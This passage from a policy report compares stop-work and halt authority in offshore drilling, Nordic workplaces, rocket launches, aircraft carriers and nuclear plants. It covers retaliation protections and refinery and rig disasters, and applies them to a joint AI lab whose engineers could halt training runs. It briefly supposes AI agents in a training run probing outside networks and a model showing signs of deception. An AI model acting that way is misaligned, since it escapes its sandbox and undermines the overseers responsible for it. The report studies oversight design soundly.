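Ordinary employees have a weaker power. In Norway they must stop their work if they think continuing would endanger life or health. In Sweden they must alert the employer or a safety representative to immediate and serious danger, and they are not liable for damage caused by leaving the work undone while they wait for a decision. Only the representative can halt other people's work in a way that binds the employer until the inspectorate decides.

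Norway also applies its law offshore, where the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority takes the inspectorate's role. An American and a Norwegian platform with the same equipment and hazards can therefore differ in who may end a halt. Someone the operator selected can end it on the American platform, while a public authority decides on the Norwegian one if the safety representative and the employer still disagree.

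The Nordic model would be hard to copy because both laws protect the life and health of employees, and an engineer who supervises a training run is rarely in physical danger. The people at risk from a stolen or misbehaving AI model are mostly outside the building, so a joint lab would have to define the danger much more broadly.

The lab would also need its own equivalent of the inspectorate. A labour inspector can judge a scaffold quickly, but few outsiders could do the same with a training run. Neither law sets a deadline in hours for the decision. If the outside body took three weeks to understand the evidence, every disputed halt would last three weeks, and engineers might become reluctant to order one. The lab would probably need a small standing panel, independent of the director, with access to the run's data before any dispute arises.

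### Holding a launch

Work on an offshore platform continues unless someone stops it, whereas a rocket stays on the ground until the launch team agrees that it can launch.

Launch commit criteria are the conditions that must be met before liftoff, such as limits on tank pressure, temperature and wind. One of the US lightning criteria generally requires a 30-minute wait after lightning in a thunderstorm if the rocket's path would come within 10 nautical miles of the storm. Engineers agree on these limits before the countdown, when nobody is under pressure to meet that day's launch window.

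Shortly before launch, a director polls the team over a voice channel. The person responsible for each area, such as propulsion, weather or range safety, answers "go" or "no go", and silence doesn't count as a "go". A "no go" normally leads to a hold, which stops the countdown clock while the team works on the problem.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 launch rules, 14 CFR part 450, require commercial operators to specify, by name or job title, who may give "hold/resume", "go/no go" and abort commands. Arrangements vary between companies, but many launch teams let any engineer at a console call a hold in the final minutes, because there is no time to explain the problem to the director first. The launch director usually decides when to resume, after the responsible engineers report that the problem is solved.

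Near the end of a launch countdown, people react too slowly to problems, so computers can stop the launch. On the space shuttle, the final poll took place during a planned hold with nine minutes left on the clock. A ground computer then ran the countdown and checked measurements against the launch criteria, and it could stop the clock. The shuttle's own computers took over with 31 seconds left. Five times between 1984 and 1994, they shut down the main engines after ignition but before liftoff. On August 18, 1994, they did so 1.9 seconds before *Endeavour* was due to leave the pad, because a turbine temperature was too high. NASA replaced all three engines and launched the shuttle six weeks later.

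Holding a launch does far less harm than losing a rocket, but it can still force a postponement. SpaceX's Falcon 9 uses propellants chilled far below their usual temperature, and they warm up during a delay, so a late hold often ends the attempt for the day.

AI developers could use both methods. A poll would suit decisions with a clear starting point, such as beginning a large training run or releasing a model. The joint lab's security, evaluation and engineering teams would each have to say "go". During a training run, the power to call a hold would be more useful, because polling the whole team every few minutes for three months would be impractical.

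### Destroying a rocket in flight

After liftoff a hold is no longer possible, and a different person has the power to stop the flight. The range safety officer, whom the US Space Force now calls the mission flight control officer, can send a radio command that destroys a rocket if it threatens people on the ground. The launch director of the company that owns the rocket has an interest in giving a failing rocket a few more seconds to recover, but the officer works for the launch range, so the company cannot overrule the decision.

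The officer follows criteria that analysts prepare before the flight by drawing limits around populated areas and calculating where debris would land. If the rocket is heading across a limit, or the officer can no longer tell where it is going, the rules may require its destruction. A fault alone is not grounds for destroying the rocket. Firefly Aerospace's first Alpha rocket lost one of its four engines about 15 seconds after leaving Vandenberg on September 2, 2021. It kept climbing for about two more minutes, and the range destroyed it only after it had begun to tumble.

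Many rockets now carry an automatic system that compares their position with the same kind of limits and can destroy the vehicle without a command from the ground. People make the judgement before launch, when they choose the limits. The system can trigger without destroying the rocket promptly. On Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023, the automatic system fired its explosives, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds. SpaceX had to strengthen the system before the next flight.

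For the most dangerous flights, the 2020 rules require a flight safety system with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. To show this by testing alone, an operator would need nearly 3,000 tests without a failure. If a system works with probability 0.999, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995. Operators therefore have to rely on design analysis and component tests as well. An AI laboratory that tested its shutdown system 20 times without a failure could claim a reliability of only about 86% at the same confidence.

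Destroying a rocket is irreversible, which helps explain why so few people can order it. The closest equivalent in AI would be deleting a model's weights and all its checkpoints, whereas pausing a training run is more like holding a launch. A joint lab could let many engineers pause a run but reserve deletion for a few people following criteria the governments had agreed on.

### Aircraft carrier flight decks

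Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that even the most junior sailors on an aircraft carrier can suspend flight operations, while a junior refinery worker can only recommend that a unit shut down. The researchers went to sea to learn how young crews with constant turnover could run flight operations so safely.

Part of their answer was that many people check the same thing. Before each landing, the crew must set the arresting gear, the cables that catch the plane, for that aircraft's type and weight. Several people in different parts of the ship confirm the setting aloud over communication channels. The researchers noticed that most of the talk on these channels contained little new information, but experienced sailors listened for anything unexpected and reacted at once when they heard it.

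La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, described how authority on an aircraft carrier changes with the pace of work. In quiet periods, orders follow rank. When planes are taking off and landing quickly, the people with the most relevant skills direct the work, and senior officers may defer to them. In an emergency, the crew switches to assignments it has rehearsed. The sailor's right to stop work on the deck is part of a wider system in which everyone expects authority to shift between people.

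One sailor's report can interrupt flight operations on an aircraft carrier. In *The Arrogance of Optimism*, Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm (1995) describe a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the seaman received a commendation at a ceremony on deck, even though the seaman had caused the disruption by losing the tool.

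When flight operations on the deck stop, planes already in the air keep burning fuel and may need to refuel or divert. The crew can manage this because it trains constantly for interrupted landings, and most stops are short. Officers in charge of the deck decide when flying resumes. Researchers closely observed a few ships but did not compare them with carriers where junior sailors lacked the power to stop operations, so the studies cannot show how many accidents this power prevented.

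An AI laboratory could give junior staff a similarly broad power to pause a training run if it made pauses routine and cheap.

### Comparing the rules

In most of these cases, the person who restarts the work belongs to, or was chosen by, the organisation that bears the cost of the halt. Norway and Sweden are the clear exceptions, because a public authority settles any dispute.

| Setting | Who may stop | Ground | How much stops | Who restarts |
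|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore platform | All personnel, including contractors | Imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | The dangerous work, or the worker's own task | Holder of ultimate work authority, whom the operator selects |
| California refinery, refusal | Any employee, including contractors' employees | Task could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm | The worker's own task | Not specified |
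| California refinery, shutdown | Qualified operator in charge of the unit; anyone may recommend it | Process safety hazard, with no need for imminence | Part or all of the process | Employer, after a safety review that includes workers |
| US Department of Energy site | Contractors' employees | To decline a task: reasonable belief in imminent serious harm and too little time for normal reporting. To stop work: imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards | The worker's own task, or the dangerous work | Depends on the site's procedures |
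| Norwegian workplace | Elected safety representative | Representative considers life or health in immediate danger, with no other way to avert it | As much work as the representative considers necessary | Inspectorate decides if the dispute continues |
| Swedish workplace | Safety representative | Immediate and serious danger that the employer does not remedy at once | The dangerous work | Representative lifts the stop, or the inspectorate decides |
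| Rocket before liftoff | People whom the operator designates, often any console engineer; also computers | Broken launch commit criterion or a "no go" | The countdown | Usually the launch director, once engineers report the problem solved |
| Rocket in flight | Range safety officer or an automatic system | Flight limits that analysts set beforehand | The flight, permanently | Nobody |
| Aircraft carrier deck | Any sailor on deck | Danger to flight operations | Take-offs and landings | Officers in charge of the deck |

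## How are people who stop work protected from retaliation?

An employer can punish someone for stopping work without mentioning the stop, for example by giving a contractor's next job to somebody else or moving an engineer to an unimportant project. Legal protection against this depends on what the worker did. The law protects workers most broadly when they report a danger. It gives them less protection when they refuse their own task, and usually only if they fear serious injury or the task is illegal. Very few laws expressly protect a worker who halts the work of others, although Norway and Sweden shield safety representatives from claims for the cost of a halt.

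### Whirlpool v. Marshall

The leading US case on refusing dangerous work, *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), began at an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, a wire-mesh screen hung about 20 feet above the factory floor to catch objects that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers who cleared the screen sometimes had to step onto it. Several had fallen partly through, and one had fallen to the floor and survived. On June 28, 1974, another worker fell through and died.

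Whirlpool then banned its staff from stepping on the screen or its frame. Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was unsafe and complained to the plant's maintenance superintendent. On July 9 they asked the safety director how to reach the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The director told them, but warned that they "had better stop and think about what [they] were doing". Deemer called OSHA that day. The next night their foreman ordered them to work on a section of the old screen, apparently in violation of the ban, and they refused. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

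The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 does not mention a right to refuse work. Section 11(c) forbids employers to punish workers for using "any right afforded by" the act, and a Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, interprets those rights to include refusing a task in rare emergencies. Whirlpool argued that Congress could not have intended this, because Congress had dropped a proposal to let federal officials shut down a dangerous plant for a few days and would not have given that power to ordinary employees.

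The court unanimously upheld the regulation, partly because it gave employees much less power than Whirlpool claimed. Employees may refuse work to avoid a danger to themselves, but they cannot halt the work, order the employer to fix the danger, or clear other people out of the area.

Refusing work is also risky. The court noted that an employer may discipline or dismiss a worker if a judge later finds the refusal unreasonable or in bad faith. More than five and a half years after the two men refused, the court left open whether Whirlpool owed them their six hours' pay.

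### When is a refusal protected?

A 2016 memo by the head of OSHA's whistleblower directorate, Garrahan's *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, divides the regulation's test into five conditions:

- The worker reasonably fears death or serious injury.
- The refusal is in good faith.
- The worker has no reasonable alternative, such as a safer way to do the task.
- There is too little time to remove the danger through the normal enforcement channels.
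- Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger, without success.

A worker's fear is reasonable if a reasonable person in the same circumstances would conclude that the danger was real. A worker who is honestly mistaken can therefore be protected, but only if they had good grounds for their belief.

Garrahan found that OSHA staff had applied the condition about time too strictly. In one case, an employer assigned a labourer to a forklift he said he had never been trained to use, and fired him about ten minutes after he refused. OSHA dismissed his complaint because he hadn't contacted the agency, without checking whether he'd had time to.

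Engineers who supervise a training run would usually fail the first condition, because they are rarely in physical danger themselves.

Some other federal laws cover dangers to the public. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* explains that seamen may refuse duties that they reasonably fear would seriously injure other people, and truck drivers may refuse to drive a vehicle that endangers the public. The rail and transit laws also protect employees who refuse to authorise the use of hazardous equipment, track or structures, provided they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury and notify the employer where possible.

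The rail law's protection for withholding approval comes closest to protecting a halt, since a track inspector who withholds approval can stop other people's trains. An AI laboratory could create a similar position by requiring an engineer to approve a training run at regular intervals for it to continue. An engineer who had lost confidence in the run could then stop it by withholding approval. The rail law would not protect that engineer, but a new law could copy its wording.

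A union can also negotiate a broader right to refuse work, but OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* warns that the agency cannot enforce such a contract. The union would have to enforce it itself, usually through arbitration.

### Thirty days to complain

A worker has only 30 days after the retaliation to file a complaint under section 11(c). That may be enough after a dismissal, but disguised retaliation can take longer to recognise. An engineer whose manager moves her to a different team in March may accept the official explanation until she discovers in June that the new team has no work for her.

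OSHA investigates the complaint, but only the Labor Department can sue the employer under section 11(c). If the department declines, the worker cannot sue under that section. The department must show that the employer would not have acted as it did if the worker had not engaged in protected activity. If it succeeds, a court can order the employer to reinstate the worker with back pay.

### The nuclear rules

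Nuclear workers have stronger protection under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which gives them 180 days to complain to the Labor Department about retaliation. The law protects them when they report a suspected violation to their employer or the NRC, testify, or refuse to take part in a practice that nuclear law forbids. A refusal is protected only if they have told the employer why they think the practice is illegal.

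The largest difference is the burden of proof. The worker only has to show that the protected act was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway.

Suppose a manager dismisses an inspector partly for a safety report and partly for being late. Under section 11(c), the Labor Department has to show that the inspector would have kept the job if not for the report. Under section 211, the employer has to show convincingly that it would have dismissed the inspector for lateness alone, perhaps with records of other people it dismissed for being late.

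A worker who wins a retaliation case can get reinstatement, back pay, compensation and legal costs. If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within a year, the worker can take the case to federal court.

The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.7, adds penalties for the employer. The agency can fine a plant's owner or its contractor, up to a maximum of more than $300,000 per violation per day, and can suspend or revoke the plant's licence. It cannot order the owner to give the worker's job back, so the worker must file a separate complaint with the Labor Department. Plant owners have good reason to fear a regulator that can take away their licence, but that threat would be harder to reproduce for AI developers, who generally don't need a licence to train a model.

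Neither rule mentions an operator who scrams a reactor. But a federal appeals court read section 211 broadly in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984). It held that employers may not dismiss quality control inspectors for doing their jobs too well, even if the inspectors raised problems only inside the company. An operator who scrams the reactor following plant procedures is also doing an assigned job and could make a similar argument.

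In *Pennsyl v. Catalytic* (1984), the Secretary of Labor decided that nuclear workers are protected when they refuse work they reasonably believe is unsafe. That protection ends once the responsible people have investigated the hazard, found the work safe and explained why. The same limit would make sense for AI. The law could protect an engineer's first halt without protecting repeated halts over a concern that reviewers had already answered.

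The Department of Energy gives its contractors' employees more protection. Its worker safety rule grants them the right to stop work "without reprisal", and a separate rule, 10 CFR 708, provides a complaint process with a 90-day filing limit. That process covers workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear serious injury to themselves, other employees or the public.

### Five years at Hanford

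Walter Tamosaitis was a research manager for the engineering company URS at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state. Bechtel, the main contractor, was building a plant there to turn radioactive waste into glass. Tamosaitis studied whether the waste would mix properly in the plant's tanks, because poor mixing could let explosive gas or plutonium build up.

Bechtel had until June 30, 2010 to close the mixing issue, and several million dollars in fees depended on meeting that deadline. Tamosaitis brought a list of about 50 unresolved concerns to a meeting that day. Two days later, URS removed him from the project. It kept him on the payroll but moved him to a basement office with little meaningful work.

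He complained to the Labor Department within the month. After more than a year without a final decision, he took the case to federal court, which ruled against him in 2012 without a trial. URS laid him off in October 2013. In 2014 an appeals court revived the case, finding enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Bechtel had pressed for his removal because of his whistleblowing, and that URS knew this when it removed him. URS settled for $4.1 million in August 2015 without admitting wrongdoing.

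Even under the stronger law, a senior engineer with good documents needed five years to get a substantial payment, and he never returned to the project. A joint lab could face a similar problem if a member government pressed a contractor to remove an engineer who had halted a run.

### What happens to most complaints

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that about a fifth of the whistleblower complaints OSHA closed in fiscal year 2007 ended in the worker's favour, nearly all of them through settlements. In 2020 the Labor Department's inspector general found that investigations took 279 days on average, although Section 11(c) gives the department 90 days to tell the worker its decision.

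The pandemic put more strain on the system. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, counted 1,744 complaints of retaliation over Covid-19 concerns by early August 2020. OSHA had dismissed or closed 54% of them without investigating and had resolved 2%.

These numbers don't measure how many complaints deserved to succeed. Some workers had no case, and a settlement may reflect the cost of a lawsuit more than the strength of the evidence. The Covid figures come from the first few months, when many complaints were still open. Nuclear workers file only a few dozen complaints a year under section 211, too few for a reliable comparison with section 11(c).

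OSHA closed 165 section 11(c) complaints in fiscal year 2014, and 138 the year after, because it decided that the law did not protect the worker's refusal to work. According to Garrahan, these were only 3.9% and 3.3% of the section 11(c) complaints it closed administratively. But refusals caused a good deal of confusion. About 22% of the cases that OSHA's reviewers discussed in 2014 involved a possible misuse of the refusal test.

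### Does "without fear of reprisal" mean anything offshore?

Despite those words, the US offshore rule gives a worker who is punished for stopping a task no way to recover a job or lost wages. BSEE, the offshore regulator, can act against an operator that breaks the rule, which may deter retaliation but doesn't compensate the worker.

Commenters who wanted stop-work programmes to remain voluntary pointed out to BSEE that workers had hesitated to use them in past accidents because they feared reprisal, according to the Federal Register notice. BSEE replied that a mandatory programme would make everyone aware of their responsibility, but it did not explain how awareness would help a worker whose employer retaliated anyway.

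*Whistleblowing Could Leave Oil Rig Workers at Risk* (Hilzenrath, 2017) reports that the US Chemical Safety Board, after investigating the Deepwater Horizon disaster, recommended creating a process for offshore workers to seek redress for retaliation, including retaliation for trying to stop work. In June 2017, an official at the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement replied that this was outside the agency's authority. The board's staff then proposed closing the recommendation.

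In 2010 the House of Representatives voted 315 to 93 for a bill to protect offshore whistleblowers, but the bill died in the Senate. The White House had backed it in Obama's *Statement of Administration Policy*, which described protection for workers who refused a task because they believed in good faith that it could cause injury, illness or public harm such as an oil spill. A worker who suffered retaliation would have received reinstatement, back pay and damages. Supporters were still trying 12 years later, when a member introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Offshore Oil and Gas Worker Whistleblower Protection Act* (2022).

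Many of the people on a platform work for contractors. *District Court Rules That BSEE Has No Statutory Authority* (Berber-Thayer and Reagen, 2017) reports a December 2016 ruling that BSEE could not enforce its safety rules against contractors. Under that ruling, BSEE could not penalise a drilling contractor for dismissing a worker who had stopped a job.

Some offshore workers may have other options. For example, mobile drilling rigs count as vessels, so some crew members may be able to use the seamen's law. But a worker who has to decide within seconds whether to stop a lift is unlikely to know which statute applies.

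### The law for AI staff

AI staff have often lacked even basic protection for reporting a danger. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

They also describe a more ambiguous case. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a court might struggle too, so the outcome of such a case could depend on who has the burden of proof.

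California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law's burden of proof resembles that of section 211.

Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only about "catastrophic" risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. But SB 53 also protects employees who report that their company has broken the act, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If a company commits in its framework to halt training at some threshold and then trains past it, an employee covered by the act could report the breach without having to argue that the risk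 was catastrophic.

Congress could weaken SB 53. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The draft includes its own whistleblower protections.

**European Union.** Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. Once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for its actions. The directive lists disguised forms of retaliation, such as changed duties and poor appraisals. It covers only breaches of the law, but ignoring a serious danger may be a breach, because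 the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be illegal. The bill would apply the contributing-factor test, and workers who proved retaliation could get reinstatement and double back pay. Workers could go to court if the Labor Department had not decided within 180 days, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

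The bill has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill-tracking page, lists no action after its referral to committee that day. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the bill's best chance of reaching a vote, but the amendment was still only a proposal when they published their article in August.

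### Would these laws protect an engineer who halts a run?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company sees that the agents in a training run are probing outside networks. She stops the run and emails the director to explain why. SB 53 might protect the email, as would the Senate bill if Congress passed it. But none of the three AI measures mentions stopping a run, so the company could still discipline her for interrupting an expensive computation.

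| Law | Reporting | Refusing one's own task | Halting others' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) | Workplace safety complaints | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury, with no time for an inspection | No |
| Section 211 | Suspected nuclear violations | Illegal practices, and unsafe work until someone has investigated and explained | Not expressly |
| US rail and transit laws | Safety and security concerns | Illegal acts or imminent danger | Refusing to authorise hazardous equipment or track |
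| US offshore rule | Anonymous reports to the regulator | Right to refuse, but no remedy for the worker | Right to stop work, but no remedy for the worker |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of the AI Act | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Violations, security weaknesses and serious dangers | No | No |

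The engineer's email could still help her because, under a contributing-factor test, the company would have to prove that it would have punished her for the halt even if she had reported nothing. That would be difficult when the halt and the email came within minutes of each other, unless the company had a clear rule against unauthorised halts and had enforced it before. Garrahan similarly advises OSHA's investigators that, even if a refusal itself is unprotected, they should check whether the employer was really punishing an earlier safety complaint.

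The Senate bill also protects only a "lawful act", so a company might argue that an engineer who stopped a run without permission had used its computers illegally. Her case would be much stronger if her job description gave her the authority to halt runs.

General employment law offers partial protection. California bars retaliation against employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. New York extends this protection to activity that the employee reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer in New York could refuse to supervise a dangerous run, but the company could ask somebody else to do it.

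British law comes closer to protecting the act of stopping work. Section 100 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 bars employers from dismissing an employee for taking "appropriate steps" to protect themselves or other people from a danger that they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" includes the public. Stopping a training run could plausibly be an appropriate step. The engineer would still have to show that she reasonably believed the danger was imminent, which would be easier if agents were attacking a network than if a model showed early signs of deception. She could also lose protection if she had acted very carelessly.

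Anonymity is a poor substitute for legal protection for people who halt a training run. For a US government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel in which a surrogate speaks for the worried employee, who can then stay anonymous. The channel would have to resolve concerns, not just record them. Anonymity could work well for reports, but a halt normally leaves a record of who ordered it, and on a night shift there may be only one person who could have done so. Lawmakers would have to make halting a run in good faith a legally protected act, and a joint lab with the legal immunities of an international organisation would need an equivalent rule of its own.

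## Do people use the authority when they have it?

People often don't use the authority, even when they have little reason to fear retaliation. Airline pilots rarely get into trouble for abandoning a landing, but they abandon only about 3% of the landings that their airlines' rules say they should. Workers at a California refinery and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop work before major accidents and did not use it. Low use isn't inevitable, though, since Toyota's assembly workers signal problems thousands of times a week.

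### Why pilots keep landing

Below a certain height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather, an airliner should be at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and most airlines require the pilots to go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again. Flight data show how often this rule applied and how often crews followed it, and very few employers can count missed chances to stop work as well as this.

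*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, puts unstable approaches at 3.5% to 4% of all landing approaches. Crews go around in only about 3% of those and land in the other 97% or so.

These landings usually end well. In June 2025 a Virgin Australia crew approaching Sydney missed an autopilot setting and drifted above the correct path. ATSB's *Missed approach not conducted for unstable approach* (2025) describes how the captain took manual control to regain it, and the crew landed even though the aircraft had not met the criteria in time. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) warns that crews and airlines can mistake such outcomes for evidence that the margin was acceptable. By its figures, continuing an unstable approach makes a hard landing, tail strike or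 other adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. The report also found that UK crews were continuing more unstable approaches than before.

To find out why, Blajev and Curtis's project surveyed 2,340 pilots. The researchers randomly assigned those who had recently experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing to recall one or the other. The pilots' average answers, on a scale from 1 to 6, were as follows.

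| Question | Recalled a go-around | Recalled an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Was the instability risky or unmanageable? | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Did you expect the company to support a go-around? | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Were you confident you could fly a go-around? | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Do you feel you made the right decision? | 5.74 | 3.51 |

Fear of punishment explains very little of this. Both groups expected their company's support, and only 4% to 7% said it reprimanded pilots for going around. The groups differed mainly in how dangerous the approach had seemed to them. Part of that difference probably reflected real danger, because the pilots who recalled a go-around had met wind shear and poor visibility more often. Both groups' memories may also have changed once they knew how the flight ended.

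Prompts from colleagues also mattered. In the whole survey, 56% of the pilots who recalled a go-around said someone had prompted the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those who recalled landing.

Many pilots also thought the rule was unrealistic. Being slightly too fast matters less on a long, dry runway than on a short, wet one, but most policies treat the two alike. Go-arounds have their own dangers, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in about one in ten. The 3% figure therefore shows that pilots disregard the rule, but not that all the other landings were mistakes. An AI laboratory could have the same problem if it set its halt triggers so low that engineers learned to ignore them.

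Airline managers did little about this, partly because few of them knew. Blajev and Curtis also report a survey of 128 managers. Only 34 would estimate the industry's compliance rate, and their average guess was 20%. Most invited managers never completed the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject.

### What workers say they would do

Outside aviation, most evidence comes from asking people what they have done or would do. In 2010 the RAD Group, a safety consultancy, surveyed 2,600 workers, mainly in oil and gas services. They said they stepped in only 39% of the time when they saw an unsafe act. The two main reasons for staying silent were that the other person might become angry or defensive, and that speaking up probably wouldn't work.

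Peer-reviewed studies are less precise about how often people stop work. In *Injury Profiles Associated with Artisanal and Small-Scale Gold Mining in Tarkwa, Ghana*, 45 of 371 miners (12.1%) said they had refused to work at least once because of safety concerns. Their reasons included missing protective equipment, weakened tunnel roofs and machines that stayed broken after several complaints. The survey did not count how often the other miners had faced similar dangers, so the figure does not show how often miners refuse to work when they face danger.

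Retaliation matters much more to workers who are easy to replace. The construction workers interviewed for *A qualitative investigation of Hispanic construction worker perspectives* feared that they would lose their job, or not be hired for the next one, if they complained about a ladder. One worked for three days with an injured hand because his supervisor had threatened to replace him. These interviews show why the protections that work for an airline captain might not be enough for a contractor, though they can't establish how common the fear is.

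### The Chevron refinery fire

On August 6, 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leak in a pipe carrying hot, flammable oil from the crude unit. They could not isolate the pipe from the rest of the unit, so the only way to stop the flow was to shut the unit down. Chevron's policy gave everyone the authority and responsibility to stop unsafe work.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed what happened next in *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015). Managers reduced the flow into the unit but kept it running while firefighters removed insulation from the pipe to find the leak. Vapour escaped and a small fire started, but they put it out and carried on. About two hours after the workers found the leak, the pipe ruptured and the vapour cloud ignited. The fire endangered 19 workers.

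Several people had been worried and some recommended a shutdown, but none formally used their stop-work authority. One employee told investigators that he gave his opinion, then walked away and let the head operator decide. When another questioned the plan, a manager said it was an emergency, and the employee gave up because "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself".

The refinery had already shown signs of this reluctance. In a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics, 95% wanted a workplace where they would stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68% said they currently would. By 2010, the share who thought stopping work could get them in trouble had risen from 7% to 12%. Among managers and engineers, the share who said they would stop anyone's unsafe work fell from 77% to 64%. The CSB called both changes statistically significant, but the significance of the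 second is doubtful. Only 47 managers and engineers took part in 2008, and by a standard test, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

Workers at Richmond did stop smaller jobs, for example when someone skipped a step or wore the wrong protective equipment. Shutting down a leaking unit was harder because it was expensive and people disagreed about the danger. Running with a leak had also become normal. In April 2010, despite the operators' concerns, the refinery had kept another unit running for two days with a leaking jet fuel pipe, until the leak got much worse.

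The CSB concluded that companies should not rely on stop-work authority as a safeguard against major accidents. To use it, one person has to contradict a group, often during an emergency, after better safeguards have already failed. Managers can also use the authority to blame workers. After a fire killed four people at the Tosco refinery in 1999, managers said the workers had had the authority to stop the job and should have used it.

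Chevron has since adopted a leak protocol that lists when staff must shut down the unit, and a leak like the one in 2012 would now require a shutdown. Staff still have to recognise one of these cases, but they no longer have to persuade everyone that it is dangerous enough to justify shutting down. Training runs could have similar rules. For instance, if agents reached a network outside their test environment, the engineer on duty would have to halt the run without first weighing how much harm the agents might do.

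### Deepwater Horizon

Fixed criteria were also missing on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On April 20, 2010, gas from the well exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17, according to CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The rig's owner, Transocean, had given its crew stop-work authority years before the offshore rule required it. But BTW Media notes that, according to testimony quoted by the court that later tried the case, BP's representative on the rig, the well-site leader, had the final say on a crucial test.

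The test was supposed to show whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. The crew lowered the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock. If the cement had been sound, the pressure would have stayed at zero once they released it, but it kept coming back and eventually reached 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. The crew then opened a smaller line into the same well and saw nothing flow out.

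The two results could not both mean that the well was sealed. Crew members attributed the high reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up supposedly pressed on the fluid below, and the BP leaders accepted this. They declared the test a success at about 8 pm, and the rig exploded less than two hours later. CSB's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* lists four failures in order: the cement failed, the test was misread, the crew did not notice that the well was flowing until oil and gas had almost reached the surface, and the blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed, did not seal the well in time.

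Some of the crew may have been afraid to speak up. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster cited a March 2010 survey of the rig in which 46% of respondents felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But fear doesn't explain why experienced people accepted the bladder effect as an explanation. The commission found that neither BP nor Transocean had internal procedures for interpreting the test. If a written rule had required work to stop whenever pressure returned, the crew would not have needed to win an argument about the cause.

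Confusion over who was in charge may have caused further delay after the explosion. The rig could disconnect from the well in an emergency. Transocean's arrangements put the installation manager in command while the rig was attached to the well, but the ship's captain took over in an emergency. The US Coast Guard concluded that this arrangement may have affected the decision to disconnect. A joint lab would risk the same confusion if its director was normally in charge and a committee of governments took over in a crisis, but nobody had defined when a crisis began.

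### Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA on a conference call not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They worried about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between sections of each booster. Cold made the rubber stiff and slow to seal, and freezing temperatures were forecast. Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

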